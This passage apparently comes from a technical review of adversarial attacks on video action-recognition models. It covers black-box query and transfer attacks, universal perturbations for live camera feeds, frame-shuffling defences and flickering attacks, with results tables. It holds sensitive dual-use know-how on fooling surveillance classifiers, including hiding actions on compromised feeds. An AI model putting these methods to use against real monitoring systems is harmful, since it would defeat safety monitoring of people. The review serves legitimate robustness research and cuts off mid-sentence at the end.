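At each step, V-BAD uses three public image networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to compute which pixel changes in each frame would push the networks' internal features towards those of random noise. It keeps only the signs of these changes, which gives a pattern of +1 and −1 over the whole clip. It then divides each frame into an 8 × 8 grid of tiles and uses NES to estimate one weight per tile, with 48 queries to the victim model. Because the final step uses only signs, the weight determines only whether the attack adds the tile's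 pattern as it is or reversed. A 64-frame clip has 4,096 tiles, so the attack estimates 4,096 numbers instead of 9.6 million.

Jiang and colleagues measured a cosine of −0.0003 between the image networks' pattern and the victim's true gradient, no better than chance for inputs of this size. Correcting the pattern with the tile weights raised the cosine to 0.0047, compared with 0.0030 for NES applied pixel by pixel.

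The image networks still reduced the number of queries needed. In a test on 20 classes of UCF-101, the attack needed an average of 107,499 queries when it started from random signs, 57,361 with one image network and 49,797 with all three. The networks probably get the fine structure inside a tile partly right but its overall sign wrong, and the queries correct the sign. When the researchers grouped pixels at random instead of in tiles, which breaks up that local structure, the average rose to 77,881.

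The main experiments limited changes to 0.05 of the pixel range, about 13 grey levels, and allowed up to 300,000 queries per video. The targets were one correctly classified video from each class. The averages below exclude failed attacks.

| Victim and dataset | Untargeted: queries | Success | Targeted: queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D, UCF-101 | 3,642 | 100% | 60,687 | 98.0% |
| I3D, HMDB-51 | 1,152 | 100% | 34,260 | 96.8% |
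| I3D, Kinetics-400 | 1,012 | 100% | 54,528 | 100% |
| CNN and LSTM, UCF-101 | 784 | 100% | 84,294 | 93.1% |
| CNN and LSTM, HMDB-51 | 197 | 100% | 44,944 | 98.0% |
| CNN and LSTM, Kinetics-400 | 293 | 100% | 70,897 | 97.0% |

At 48 queries per step, the 1,012 queries on I3D and Kinetics-400 allow about 21 steps, close to the number a white-box attack uses. Targeted attacks need between 17 and 242 times as many queries. The attacker can read only the top label's probability, so the target label has to stay on top throughout. V-BAD therefore starts with a different video that already has the target label and moves it towards the original, reducing the permitted difference between the two from the full pixel range to 0.05.

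Using tiles helps V-BAD less than the size of the search suggests. On I3D and UCF-101, a version that estimated every pixel separately still succeeded on 98 per cent of videos, though it took 11,571 queries instead of 3,642. The tiles make more difference in hard cases, such as targeted attacks on the CNN and LSTM with UCF-101, where the pixel-by-pixel version succeeded on 60.4 per cent of videos within the query limit, compared with 93.1 per cent for V-BAD.

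### Leaving out frames and background

A video clip is repetitive, so an attacker might also save queries by ignoring parts of it. *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tests this with an attack that searches only the most prominent regions of the most useful frames.

They started from Opt-attack, a method for still images that searches for the direction with the shortest distance to a wrong label. The attacker moves in a straight line from the clean video towards a video of another class until the model gives a wrong label. Opt-attack measures the distance to that point by binary search. It then tries small random changes of direction, 20 at a time, to estimate which way to turn to shorten the distance.

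To choose frames, the heuristic attack removes the starting perturbation from one frame at a time. If the model still returns the wrong label with high probability, perturbing that frame is unnecessary. The attack ranks all frames this way and drops the least useful ones while the average change per pixel stays under a set bound. To choose regions, it runs a standard saliency detector, which picks out foreground objects, and keeps 60 per cent of each frame in untargeted attacks and 80 per cent in targeted ones.

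The table gives the median number of queries for untargeted attacks on 16-frame clips. LRCN is another combination of a CNN with an LSTM.

| Victim and dataset | Opt-attack | Selected frames | Selected frames and regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 17,997.5 | 16,292 | 12,940 |
| LRCN, UCF-101 | 12,359.5 | 14,713.5 | 8,421.5 |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 14,509.5 | 13,536.5 | 10,616 |
| LRCN, HMDB-51 | 18,655 | 15,369.5 | 13,311.5 |

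On C3D and UCF-101, the full method reduced the number of queries by 28 per cent. The paper claims a reduction of more than 28 per cent on both datasets, but its figures for C3D and HMDB-51 give 26.8 per cent. Most of the reduction came from selecting regions. Selecting frames helped little, and on LRCN with UCF-101 it increased the number of queries, because testing frames also takes queries. In targeted attacks, testing frames used about 40 per cent of all queries. Selecting frames alone raised the median for these attacks on C3D and UCF-101 from 207,944.5 queries to 313,229, and adding regions lowered it to 167,217.

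Every attack in this comparison succeeded on 100 per cent of videos, but this success rate is less informative than V-BAD's because the method sets no firm limit on the final perturbation. It first reaches a wrong label and then makes the change as small as it can, so the size of the change is part of the result. For the untargeted attack on C3D and UCF-101, the average change over the whole clip fell from 4.25 to 3.03, presumably in grey levels, but within the altered regions it rose to 5.52. The targeted attack on LRCN and HMDB-51 used 8 per cent fewer queries, but the average change rose from 3.86 to 12.80.

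Other researchers kept every frame and made its pixels vary together. Zhang and colleagues (2020) built a motion-excited sampler to do this, according to *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022). Another method, GEO-TRAP, uses geometric transformations. A shift or change of scale takes only a few numbers to describe, however many pixels it moves, so the attacker has far fewer quantities to estimate.

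### When the model returns only a label

When a model returns only a label, without a probability, an attacker can't tell whether a change has helped until the label flips. The Dynamic Black-box Algorithm (DBA), a 2026 attack by Jing and colleagues, therefore works at the decision boundary, where the model's output switches from one label to another.

In their example, the attacker wants a video of a punch that the model labels "smile". The attack blends a video of a smile with the video of the punch. By repeated halving, it finds the blend that contains as much of the punch as possible while the model still returns "smile". At this point, faint noise is enough to tip the label either way. The attack adds many random noise arrays in turn and averages them, counting those that leave the label at "smile" as positive and the rest as negative:

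$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \phi(x_b + \sigma u_k)\,u_k$$

Here $x_b$ is the blended clip, $\sigma$ is a small constant, and $\phi$ is 1 when the model returns "smile" and −1 when it doesn't. This resembles the NES estimate, with $\phi$ in place of the loss. The attack moves the clip along $\hat{g}$, further into the region that the model labels "smile". The attack can then blend in more of the punch without losing that label, and the cycle repeats.

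Jing and colleagues prove that the expected direction approaches the true gradient as the noise gets fainter. However, the error bound in their proof grows with the square of the number of values in the clip, which makes video difficult. In practice, the step size mattered most. DBA takes large steps at first and smaller ones later. In a test with up to 400,000 queries, removing this schedule cut its success rate from 96 to 6 per cent.

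The main comparison allowed only 30,000 queries and measured the mean squared error (MSE) between the finished clip and the original. The last column shows the square root of the MSE, which gives a typical change per pixel value.

| Victim | Attack | What the attacker sees | Average queries | MSE | Typical change, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D | DBA | Label | 29,910 | 20.8 | 4.6 |
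| C3D | STDE | Label | 29,954 | 90.1 | 9.5 |
| C3D | V-BAD | Label and probability | No success | – | – |
| TSN | DBA | Label | 9,870 | 14.6 | 3.8 |
| TSN | STDE | Label | 29,875 | 39.2 | 6.3 |
| TSN | V-BAD | Label and probability | 11,750 | 14.6 | 3.8 |

TSN is a network that classifies a video from a few widely spaced frames. STDE inserts visible patches taken from another video, so it isn't designed to keep the perturbation small. V-BAD is the better comparison. It needed more queries on TSN to reach the same MSE, even though it had access to the model's output probabilities.

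V-BAD's failure on C3D is weaker evidence. DBA always aims at a particular wrong label, and in the 2019 experiments V-BAD needed between 34,260 and 84,294 queries on average for that kind of attack. If Jing and colleagues ran V-BAD the same way, their query limit would have stopped many attacks before they finished. DBA was published in 2026 but tested only on C3D and TSN, which date from 2014 and 2016, so the results don't cover recent transformers.

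### Why video perturbations transfer badly

Transfer attacks don't need to query the target model, but a perturbation computed on one video model is tuned to the frames that model is most sensitive to. These frames differ between I3D and SlowFast, for example, so a perturbation computed on I3D makes its most effective changes in frames that SlowFast's slow branch never receives.

Wei and colleagues (2022) looked for such differences among six models. They used three designs, SlowFast, the non-local network, and the Temporal Pyramid Network (TPN), each with a 50-layer and a 101-layer network. The non-local network adds a few blocks to I3D that compare every position in the clip with every other, and TPN combines features at several speeds. For 400 Kinetics-400 clips, they replaced one frame at a time with zeros and ranked the frames by how much each model's loss rose, as a measure of their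 importance to that model.

The rankings barely agreed between different designs. The rank correlation was 0.06 to 0.13, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Replacing each frame with the average of its neighbours gave similar values. A third measure, based on gradients in the networks' last layers, gave −0.02 to 0.24.

These figures fit the explanation but may overstate it. Neighbouring frames look almost alike, so removing one often changes the loss very little, and the ranking of frames with nearly equal effects is partly noise. Even the 50-layer and 101-layer versions of the same design reached only 0.19 to 0.28 in the test with zeros.

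The attack results are stronger evidence. In the white-box setting, many small steps work better than one large step. Wei and colleagues found the opposite when they transferred attacks between video models, where ten-step attacks succeeded much less often than one-step attacks. The extra steps fit the perturbation more closely to the source model, including features that no other model shares.

### Averaging over shifted clips

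If a perturbation fits one model's frame preferences too closely, the attacker can blur them. Temporal translation, the method that Wei and colleagues propose, shifts the clip by several frames in each direction, computes a gradient for every shifted version, moves each gradient back into place and averages them:

$$g = \sum_{i=-L}^{L} w_i\, T_{-i}\Big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}\big(T_i(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big)$$

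$T_i$ shifts the clip by $i$ frames, and frames that leave one end re-enter at the other. The weights $w_i$ are largest for small shifts. The main experiments use $L = 7$, so each step needs 15 gradients instead of one.

A source model might react strongly to every fourth frame, so that the gradient for the unshifted clip is large in frames 1, 5 and 9. Shifting the clip by one frame puts neighboring frames in those positions, so the gradient, once moved back to line up with the original clip, is large in those neighbors instead. Averaging the gradients over all the shifts largely removes the four-frame pattern but keeps whatever depends on a frame's content.

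The researchers computed perturbations of at most 16 grey levels on the 101-layer version of each design and tested them on the other models. They used the ordinary loss, which rises as the model loses confidence in the correct label. They also added temporal translation to three existing attacks. One averages over small shifts of the picture, one carries momentum from earlier steps, and one is designed to change which parts of the picture the source model attends to. The table gives average success rates on the hidden models.

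| Attack | Steps | Kinetics-400 alone | With temporal translation | UCF-101 alone | With temporal translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial shifts | 1 | 54.38% | 63.22% | 45.96% | 52.48% |
| Momentum | 10 | 40.60% | 63.50% | 33.58% | 44.80% |
| Attention | 10 | 8.52% | 10.58% | 9.98% | 12.87% |

Temporal translation alone achieved an average success rate of 61.56 per cent on Kinetics-400 and 48.60 per cent on UCF-101. It helped most when the source was the non-local network or SlowFast. When the source was TPN, it improved the one-step attack on the 101-layer SlowFast by less than one point, and Wei and colleagues conclude that TPN depends less on temporal patterns. The order of the frames also mattered. When they moved frames to random positions instead of shifting the whole clip, the success rate of the ten-step attack fell from 43.37 to 23.25 per cent.

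These success rates are well below those of white-box attacks. Temporal translation failed on more than a third of Kinetics-400 clips and about half of UCF-101 clips, even though it could change each pixel value four times as much as the dense white-box attack by Hwang and colleagues.

### Attacking a video model through an image model

If source models have misleading temporal preferences, an attacker might use a source with none at all. Wei and colleagues did this in a second 2022 attack, usually called I2V (image to video). Wang, Guo and Wang (2023), who extended it in *Global-Local Characteristic Excited Cross-Modal Attacks from Images to Videos*, describe how it works. The attack passes every frame through an image network and changes the pixels until the network's internal features look as different as possible from those of the clean frame. For a clip of $T$ frames, the attacker minimises:

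$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \cos\big(h(x_t),\; h(x_t+\delta_t)\big)$$

Here $h$ gives the features in one middle layer of the image network. The formula contains no action label or video model. It also treats the clip as a set of unrelated pictures, since frame order does not affect the sum.

Wang, Guo and Wang added two terms that combine or compare frames of the video. One applies the same loss to blends of two frames, so that each frame's perturbation also has to work when mixed with another's. The other makes the features of neighbouring frames less alike, to disrupt any cues the victim model uses from gradual change between frames.

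They tested both versions on the same six models that Wei and colleagues used for temporal translation. The limit was again 16 grey levels, and the attack took 60 steps. The table gives average success rates. The I2V figures come from their own rerun, which came within 3.3 points of the original averages.

| Source network | I2V, Kinetics-400 | Extended attack, Kinetics-400 | I2V, UCF-101 | Extended attack, UCF-101 |
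|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 57.83% | 62.25% | 39.43% | 45.87% |
| SqueezeNet | 55.42% | 62.29% | 36.30% | 44.55% |
| VGG-16 | 56.42% | 69.50% | 36.63% | 46.70% |
| ResNet-101 | 75.79% | 79.58% | 61.23% | 68.82% |
| Several networks together | 78.83% | 82.29% | 68.16% | 72.61% |

Attacks computed on an image network worked about as well as those computed on a video network. On Kinetics-400, I2V had an average success rate of 81.69 per cent using the image network DenseNet-121. The best attack computed on a video model, TPN, reached 82.63 per cent with an extra fine-tuning stage and 67.75 per cent without it.

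A perturbation made without any motion information can still defeat an action recognition model, probably because these models rely heavily on appearance, as Hwang and colleagues found when they removed all motion from the clips. An attack that spoils the objects and scenery in each frame removes most of the information such a model uses.

The extension's results support the same conclusion. With VGG-16 as the source on Kinetics-400, blending frames raised the success rate by almost 10 points, from 56.42 to 66.04 per cent. Disturbing neighbouring frames raised it by only 2.3 points, and slightly lowered it when SqueezeNet was the source. Image-based attacks might do considerably worse on Something-Something V2, where labels depend much more on motion, but neither Wei and colleagues nor Wang, Guo and Wang report a test on it.

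The victim models also had more in common with the source models than "black-box" implies. All six victims were built on ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 with filters extended through time, and ResNet-101 was by far the best single source in the table. A hidden model with a different architecture could be harder to attack.

None of the six models was a transformer. For newer designs, the closest evidence is Lu and colleagues' attack on AdaTAD, which they computed on the public encoder that AdaTAD uses. Because the two models are so closely related, the result doesn't show how well such attacks transfer to an unrelated transformer.

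### The knowledge and access these attacks assume

In these experiments, the model's parameters are hidden, but the attacker still knows its input format. Jing and colleagues sample, resize and crop each video before perturbing it, so the perturbed clip goes directly into the model. In the temporal-translation experiments, the source model and all the victim models took the same 32 frames at 224 × 224 pixels. An attacker facing a real hidden system would have to guess which frames it keeps and how it shrinks them.

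Query attacks also need very precise control over the input. V-BAD tests each direction by adding noise with a strength of one thousandth of the pixel range in untargeted attacks and one millionth in targeted ones, spread over all the values in a tile. For frames of 224 × 224 pixels, the untargeted noise typically changes each value by about 0.005 grey levels. An ordinary video file stores whole grey levels, so saving the clip would erase or distort the change the attacker wants to measure. A service that accepts only compressed uploads would therefore be much harder to attack than the models in the experiments, which received exact numbers. The attacker could use stronger noise, but the gradient estimate would then be less accurate.

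Querying the model is even harder through a camera. The attacker would have to show the camera the same scene thousands of times with differences far smaller than one grey level, but sensor noise alone changes pixel values by more than that between two recordings of a motionless room. An attacker who bought an identical camera might avoid this problem by feeding files directly into its recognition software. However, the resulting perturbation would fit the recorded clip, and the attacker would still need a way to insert it into the target camera's feed.

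Transfer attacks don't require repeated measurements or any output from the victim model, but the attacker must still set individual pixels. The perturbations in the transfer experiments differ from pixel to pixel and from frame to frame, stay within 16 grey levels, and were computed for one particular clip. The attacker had that whole clip beforehand, which isn't possible with a live feed.

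## Perturbing a live stream without knowing when clips begin

An attacker who has broken into a live feed has two problems that don't arise with a stored file. The camera has not yet recorded the frames the perturbation must change, and the attacker doesn't know which frame the model will treat as the start of a clip.

Li and colleagues raised both problems in a 2018 preprint and published a revised version the following year as *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Neupane and colleagues, 2019). Their attacker knows the model, C3D, and uses interception or malware to alter the video feed, not the scene in front of the camera.

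This attacker could replace the feed with old footage, but Li and colleagues argue that staff might notice. Nobody can predict when or where a care-home resident will fall, so the attacker would have to replace every camera's feed for long periods. The old footage might show the wrong weather, or the same resident in two places at once.

Computing a perturbation as the frames arrive is too slow. At 25 frames per second, with 30 gradient steps to compute a new perturbation for each frame, the attacker would need 750 backward passes per second. The gradient for the first frame of a clip also depends on the next fifteen frames, which don't exist yet. Briefly delaying the feed would let the attacker collect those frames, but the attacker would still lack the computing power and wouldn't know where each clip begins. Li and colleagues therefore compute a universal perturbation in advance and add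 it to the stream repeatedly.

### Sixteen possible starts

Suppose the perturbation has 16 frames, $p_1$ to $p_{16}$, the same number as a C3D clip, and repeats without a gap. If the model's clip begins on the frame that receives $p_1$, the clip and the perturbation are aligned. A clip that begins one frame later receives $p_2$ to $p_{16}$ and then $p_1$, and one that begins eight frames later receives $p_9$ to $p_{16}$ and then $p_1$ to $p_8$.

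The offset is the number of frames, from 0 to 15, by which the two are misaligned. An offset of 15 is only one frame out in the other direction, so 8 is the furthest from alignment. If every start is equally likely, the attacker has a 1 in 16 chance of an offset of 0.

The offset can also change from one window to the next, because many systems move the window forward by less than its own length. For a stride of $s$ frames, the number of different offsets that occur is:

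$$\frac{16}{\gcd(16,\,s)}$$

Here gcd is the greatest common divisor. With a stride of 16 the offset never changes, with a stride of 8 it alternates between two values, and with a stride of 1 it takes all sixteen values.

Li and colleagues give the example of a clip of someone applying lipstick. A universal perturbation trained for one alignment made C3D misclassify the clip at offsets 0, 1, 2 and 15, but not at the other twelve offsets. The table shows what would happen on a stream if the perturbation behaved the same way in every window.

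| Stride | Offsets that occur | Windows misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| 16 frames | 1 | All of them for 4 of the 16 starts, none for the other 12 |
| 8 frames | 2 | Half of them for 8 starts, none for the other 8 |
| 4 frames | 4 | A quarter, whatever the start |
| 1 frame | 16 | A quarter, whatever the start |

With a short stride, the model would recognise the lipstick in three windows out of four, and smoothing the scores would probably restore the right label. The attacker could hide the action completely only if the stride were as long as the clip and the windows happened to start at a point where the perturbation worked.

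### The boundary effect

Li and colleagues call this drop in attack success the boundary effect. To investigate its cause, they split the UCF-101 test videos into clips from each of the 16 possible starting points and computed a separate perturbation for each clip with the iterated gradient-sign method, so the same video frame received a different perturbation at each position in a clip. They compared these perturbations by their normalised correlation, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. For a frame at position 5 in one clip and position 9 in another, the average correlation was 0.39.

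A misaligned perturbation with a correlation of 0.39 still has some effect. In the earlier straight-line example, a perfectly matched perturbation raised the loss on a C3D clip by 6. If every frame's perturbation correlated at 0.39 with the matched one, the loss would rise by about 2.3. The correct label would then have a probability of about 10 per cent instead of 0.25 per cent, which might still be low enough for the model to choose another label.

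Some of the difference in this comparison comes from the surrounding frames, because a clip with a given frame at position 5 shares only 12 of its 16 frames with the clip that has it at position 9. To isolate the effect of position, Hwang and colleagues computed a perturbation for a clip made of one repeated frame. The pattern still differed markedly from position to position.

One possible reason is how C3D pools over time. Its pooling layers combine neighbouring outputs in pairs four times, reducing 16 time steps to one, so moving the clip by a single frame changes which frames the network combines first.

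The attack's success rate fell as the offset grew, then recovered as the offset approached 16. Against "apply lipstick" in UCF-101, the perturbation trained for one alignment succeeded on 84.49 per cent of clips at an offset of 0. Its average over all sixteen offsets was 68.26 per cent, which implies an average of about 67 per cent for the fifteen misaligned positions.

The loss was greater on Jester, a collection of short videos of 27 hand gestures. Many differ only in motion, such as sliding a hand left or right. Against "sliding hand right", the average over all offsets was 52.42 per cent.

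Li and colleagues had already trained the perturbation on clips that started at many different points in a video. This helped it work on any part of a video, but during training the perturbation itself always began at $p_1$. On a stream, the model usually receives the end of one copy of the perturbation followed by the beginning of the next, and the attacker never trained the perturbation in that order.

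### Hiding one action and sparing the rest

A universal perturbation runs all the time, so it also affects actions the attacker has no reason to hide. Li and colleagues first trained one without accounting for this. When perfectly aligned with the clips, it made C3D misclassify 84.01 per cent of the lipstick clips, but C3D then classified only 45.2 per cent of all other clips correctly. It labelled archery as "swing" and a crawling baby as "cutting in kitchen", errors that would soon show an operator that the system had failed.

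They therefore gave the perturbation two aims, to disrupt one target action and to leave the others alone:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lambda \sum_{x \in T} -\log\big(1 - Q_y(x+\delta)\big) \;+\; \sum_{x \in S} -\log Q_y(x+\delta)$$

$T$ is the set of target clips, $S$ is the set of all other clips, and $Q_y$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct label. The first sum is small when this probability is low on target clips, and the second is small when it is high on the others. A larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on getting the target clips misclassified. With $\lambda = 1$ and perfect alignment, the success rate on lipstick clips stayed at 84.49 per cent, and accuracy on the other actions was 88.03 per cent.

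Li and colleagues train a second neural network, a generator, to turn 100 random numbers into a 16-frame perturbation $\delta$, instead of adjusting the pixel values of $\delta$ directly. No value in $\delta$ is larger than 10 grey levels. They train the generator using C3D's gradients and keep C3D's own weights fixed.

To remove the dependence on alignment, they extend the same objective over every cyclic shift:

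$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{o=0}^{15}\Big[\lambda \sum_{x \in T} -\log\big(1 - Q_y(x+R_o(\delta))\big) + \sum_{x \in S} -\log Q_y(x+R_o(\delta))\Big]$$

$R_o$ shifts the perturbation by $o$ frames, wrapping round at the ends. In practice, according to their conference slides, Li and colleagues shift the perturbation by a random offset during training, so each of its frames has to work at every position in the clip. The temporal-translation attack described earlier also averages over shifts, but to make a perturbation work on other models.

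A simpler remedy is to repeat one perturbation frame on every frame of the stream. All sixteen shifts are then identical, so misalignment is impossible. This also reduces the number of values the attacker has to store from 602,112 to 37,632, but a perturbation that never changes can't introduce false motion. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks* (Pony, Naeh and Mannor, 2021) proposes another way to avoid synchronisation, a time-invariant flickering perturbation.

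Li and colleagues also suggest that an attacker could put the repeated frame on a transparent foil over the camera lens. They didn't test this, and all their results come from adding exact numbers to the model's input.

### Results for lipstick and hand gestures

The table compares the three perturbations. The figures for the one trained on a single alignment and for the cyclic one are averages over all sixteen offsets.

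| Action to hide | Perturbation | Target clips misclassified | Other clips classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applying lipstick (UCF-101) | None | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| | One alignment | 68.26% | 84.19% |
| | Cyclic | 84% | 87.52% |
| | Repeated frame | 87.58% | 83.37% |
| Sliding hand right (Jester) | None | 12.9% | 90.4% |
| | One alignment | 52.42% | 82.36% |
| | Cyclic | 85.14% | 81.03% |
| | Repeated frame | 84.64% | 80.04% |
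| Shaking hand (Jester) | None | 6.3% | 89.9% |
| | One alignment | 57.78% | – |
| | Cyclic | 79.03% | – |
| | Repeated frame | 70.92% | 54.83% |

For "shaking hand", Li and colleagues show C3D's accuracy on other clips under the one-alignment perturbation only in a graph. They give 57.78 per cent both as the one-alignment perturbation's success rate on target clips and as C3D's accuracy on other clips under the cyclic perturbation. One of these is probably a mistake, and the table uses only the first, which comes from their main account of the experiment. Their success rates on target clips include clips that C3D misclassified without any perturbation, which success rates usually exclude. If those clips stayed misclassified, the cyclic attack on "sliding hand right" succeeded on about 83 per cent of the clips that C3D had classified correctly.

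Cyclic training slightly lowered success at an offset of 0 but raised average success on every action, by 16 points for lipstick and 33 for "sliding hand right".

For lipstick, the frames of the cyclic perturbation looked much alike, which explains why repeating a single frame worked just as well. Classifying UCF-101 videos depends heavily on appearance, and the attack only had to turn "apply lipstick" into something like "apply eye makeup". For the Jester gestures, the frames differed more from one another.

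"Sliding hand right" was still easy to hide because Jester also contains "sliding two fingers right", which has the same motion, so the perturbation only has to change how the hand appears. Jester has no gesture that similar to "shaking hand", so the repeated frame hid it less often. It also reduced accuracy on the other gestures by 35 points, so an operator would probably notice the attack.

These rates also apply to single clips, but an action on a live feed usually spans several. If errors were independent, an attack that succeeds on 84 per cent of clips would succeed on three in a row 59 per cent of the time. Independence is unlikely because successive clips of one person look similar, so the perturbation may hide some people throughout and others hardly at all.

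The wrong labels can also give the attack away. Li and colleagues mention a baseball game in which the system labels the batter as applying makeup. They propose checking whether labels fit the objects in the picture and whether labels change abruptly between clips, but they tested neither check.

### Universal perturbations for hidden models

Without the model, an attacker on a live feed needs a perturbation that works on unseen videos and also transfers to an unseen model.

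In *Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2021) present U3D as the first black-box framework for this purpose. They argue that flat image perturbations may change a video more than necessary because they don't account for the features that video models extract across frames. U3D optimises a noise generator, according to Kim, Son and colleagues (2023) in *Breaking Temporal Consistency*. The attacker therefore searches for good generator settings instead of adjusting every pixel.

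Kim and colleagues compute their own universal perturbation, BTC-UAP, from photographs and an image network, without any video or video model. They took ten photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and trained a perturbation of 32 frames, limited to 16 grey levels. For a photograph $x$ and perturbation frame $\delta_n$, the attacker minimises:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{4}\cos\big(h(x+\eta_k),\,h(x+\delta_n)\big) \;+\; \sum_{j \in \{-2,-1,1,2\}}\cos\big(h(x+\delta_n),\,h(x+\delta_{n+j})\big)$$

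As in the image-based attack I2V, $h$ gives the features in one layer of the image network. The first sum makes the features of the perturbed photograph differ from those of the original, and the random noise $\eta_k$ keeps the perturbation from fitting the training photographs too closely. The second sum adds neighbouring perturbation frames to the same photograph and makes the features of the results differ from one another. Neighbouring frames of a normal video have very similar features, and BTC-UAP disrupts that similarity.

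Kim and colleagues tested it on the SlowFast, TPN and non-local models that Wei and colleagues had used for temporal translation. For comparison, they made universal versions of older attacks. The table gives average success rates on five of the six models, leaving out the 101-layer SlowFast because the first two attacks were computed on it.

| Universal attack | Source | Kinetics-400 | UCF-101 |
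|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated gradient-sign | Video model | 53.8% | 21.2% |
| Temporal translation | Video model | 65.3% | 34.5% |
| I2V | Image model | 66.2% | 32.9% |
| BTC-UAP | Image model | 79.6% | 55.0% |

Attacks succeed much less often when the attacker doesn't know the video. When Wang, Guo and Wang ran I2V separately on each UCF-101 video, its average success rate was 61 per cent, almost twice that of the universal version with the same image network.

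The Kinetics-400 figures may also be too high. Kim and colleagues count every perturbed video that the model labels wrongly and do not mention excluding those it mislabelled before perturbation. The five models averaged 72 per cent accuracy on unaltered Kinetics-400 videos, compared with 90 per cent on UCF-101. If the count includes the videos that were already mislabelled, and they stayed wrong, BTC-UAP's success rates on correctly classified videos are about 72 and 50 per cent.

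The timing results suit an attack on a live feed, where the attacker doesn't know when clips begin. Shifting the perturbation by one to eight frames made little difference to its success on 32-frame UCF-101 clips. Kim and colleagues also repeated the 32-frame perturbation to cover the 64-frame clips used for Kinetics-400, without retraining it. Even a two-frame pattern, repeated 16 times, worked comparably well. Such a pattern has just two possible alignments, and in both, every frame differs from its neighbours.

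BTC-UAP does not try to leave any actions unaffected, so it disrupts them all and would have the same trouble with a watching operator as Li and colleagues' first universal perturbation. It was tested only digitally in this study, although other researchers have since tested it as a printed texture.

### Shuffling the frames

If a perturbation depends on the position of its frames, a defender can change that position. Hwang and colleagues first tested this on 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos. They used the dense attack described earlier, which reduced accuracy on their four models to between 0.3 and 8.3 per cent.

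They then divided each attacked clip into groups of 4, 8, 16 or 32 successive frames and shuffled the frames within each group. X3D takes only 16 frames, so its largest group was 16. Each perturbation stayed on the frame it was computed for, and only its position in the clip changed. Accuracy recovered less on X3D, but on I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN it rose above 50 per cent for every group size, including groups of four, in which no frame moves more than three places.

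Shuffling disrupts a perturbation more than the misalignment that Li and colleagues studied, because an offset keeps most of the perturbation's frames in their original order. This may explain why the lipstick perturbation still worked after a shift of two frames. Dropping or repeating frames during frame-rate conversion is more disruptive than an offset but less disruptive than shuffling.

Unaltered videos usually keep their labels when their frames are shuffled because the models rely so much on appearance. A clip of a rider on a horse farm kept its label in all 100 random orders that the researchers tried, whereas a clip of someone eating chips in front of a plain wooden wall often lost it. Shuffled frames also retain some information about motion. The researchers trained a small network on artificial eight-frame clips in which only the direction of movement determined the label. With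 the frames in random order, it still picked the correct direction out of eight 28.7 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing.

The defence is a variation on this experiment. The software rebuilds the clip in blocks, filling each one with a few consecutive frames copied from a randomly chosen position nearby. With blocks of three frames, for example, if it chooses frame 14 to fill position 10, then positions 10 to 12 receive frames 14 to 16. Some frames end up appearing twice and others are left out. The model classifies ten such versions, and the software combines the results.

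The table gives accuracy with this defence. The last column is for expectation over transformation, an attack designed with knowledge of the shuffling.

| Model | Unaltered videos | Iterated attack | One-frame attack | Attack designed for shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 97.7% | 94.1% | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| SlowFast | 95.9% | 89.1% | 95.4% | 94.8% |
| ir-CSN | 88.1% | 70.3% | 86.5% | 74.3% |
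| X3D | 90.8% | 37.6% | 48.3% | 52.2% |

On ir-CSN and X3D, a perturbation computed for one frame position also works at nearby ones. The defence must move frames up to 16 places to have much effect, and moving them that far also makes the models less accurate on unaltered videos. For X3D, a defence borrowed from still images worked much better against the iterated attack. It removes noise before classification, and accuracy with it was 74.4 per cent.

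### Adapting to the shuffling

Expectation over transformation averages the gradient over many random versions of the defence, so that the perturbation works on most of them. Cyclic training does much the same for offsets, but there are only 16. With the settings chosen for I3D, the defence can arrange one clip in about 420,000 ways, which Hwang and colleagues suggest is too many for the attack to cover.

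Their test probably underestimates an attacker who knows about the defence. On all four models, the attack designed for shuffling did worse than the ordinary iterated attack, which takes no account of it. A properly optimised adaptation should do at least as well as the ordinary attack, since an informed attacker can always fall back on that. The attack designed for shuffling was also the weaker of the two when the researchers switched the defence off.

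A much simpler way to adapt is to put the same pattern on every frame, so that shuffling the frames leaves the perturbation unchanged. Without the defence, such patterns reduced the four models' accuracy to between 8.3 and 27.5 per cent. Most of that effect should survive shuffling, since shuffling has little effect on these models when the videos are unaltered, but Hwang and colleagues didn't test these patterns against the defence.

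Shuffling frames barely lowered the iterated attack's success rate in the 2026 benchmark by Plinskiy and colleagues, which often let the attacker compute gradients through the defence. Defenders therefore can't rely on shuffling to stop an attacker who controls the feed.

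## Changing only the colour and brightness of each frame

Nearly all the perturbations described so far change neighbouring pixels by different amounts, so the attacker needs access to the video data. A lamp can change the colour and brightness of a whole room from one moment to the next, but it can't control individual pixels. Pony, Naeh and Mannor designed an attack within that limit in *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks Against Video Recognition Networks*, released in 2020 and published in 2021. Their flickering perturbation adds one red, one green and one blue offset to every pixel of a frame, then a different set to the next frame.

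### 270 values for a whole clip

The main target was I3D, with clips of 90 frames at 224 × 224 pixels. A flickering perturbation for 90 frames has 90 × 3 = 270 values at any resolution, whereas changing each pixel separately in these clips would take more than 13 million. For a model that takes 16 frames, the perturbation has 48 values.

Each frame of the attacked video has only a tint or a change in brightness, with no added pattern. Viewers may take this for ordinary variation in the lighting or the camera's sensor. Pony, Naeh and Mannor spread the change over the whole clip because a jump in a few frames would look unnatural, and software that checks single images for perturbations could detect it.

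The restriction costs the attacker much of the advantage of choosing a sign for every pixel value. A uniform offset moves all the pixels of a frame together, so its gradient is the sum of theirs:

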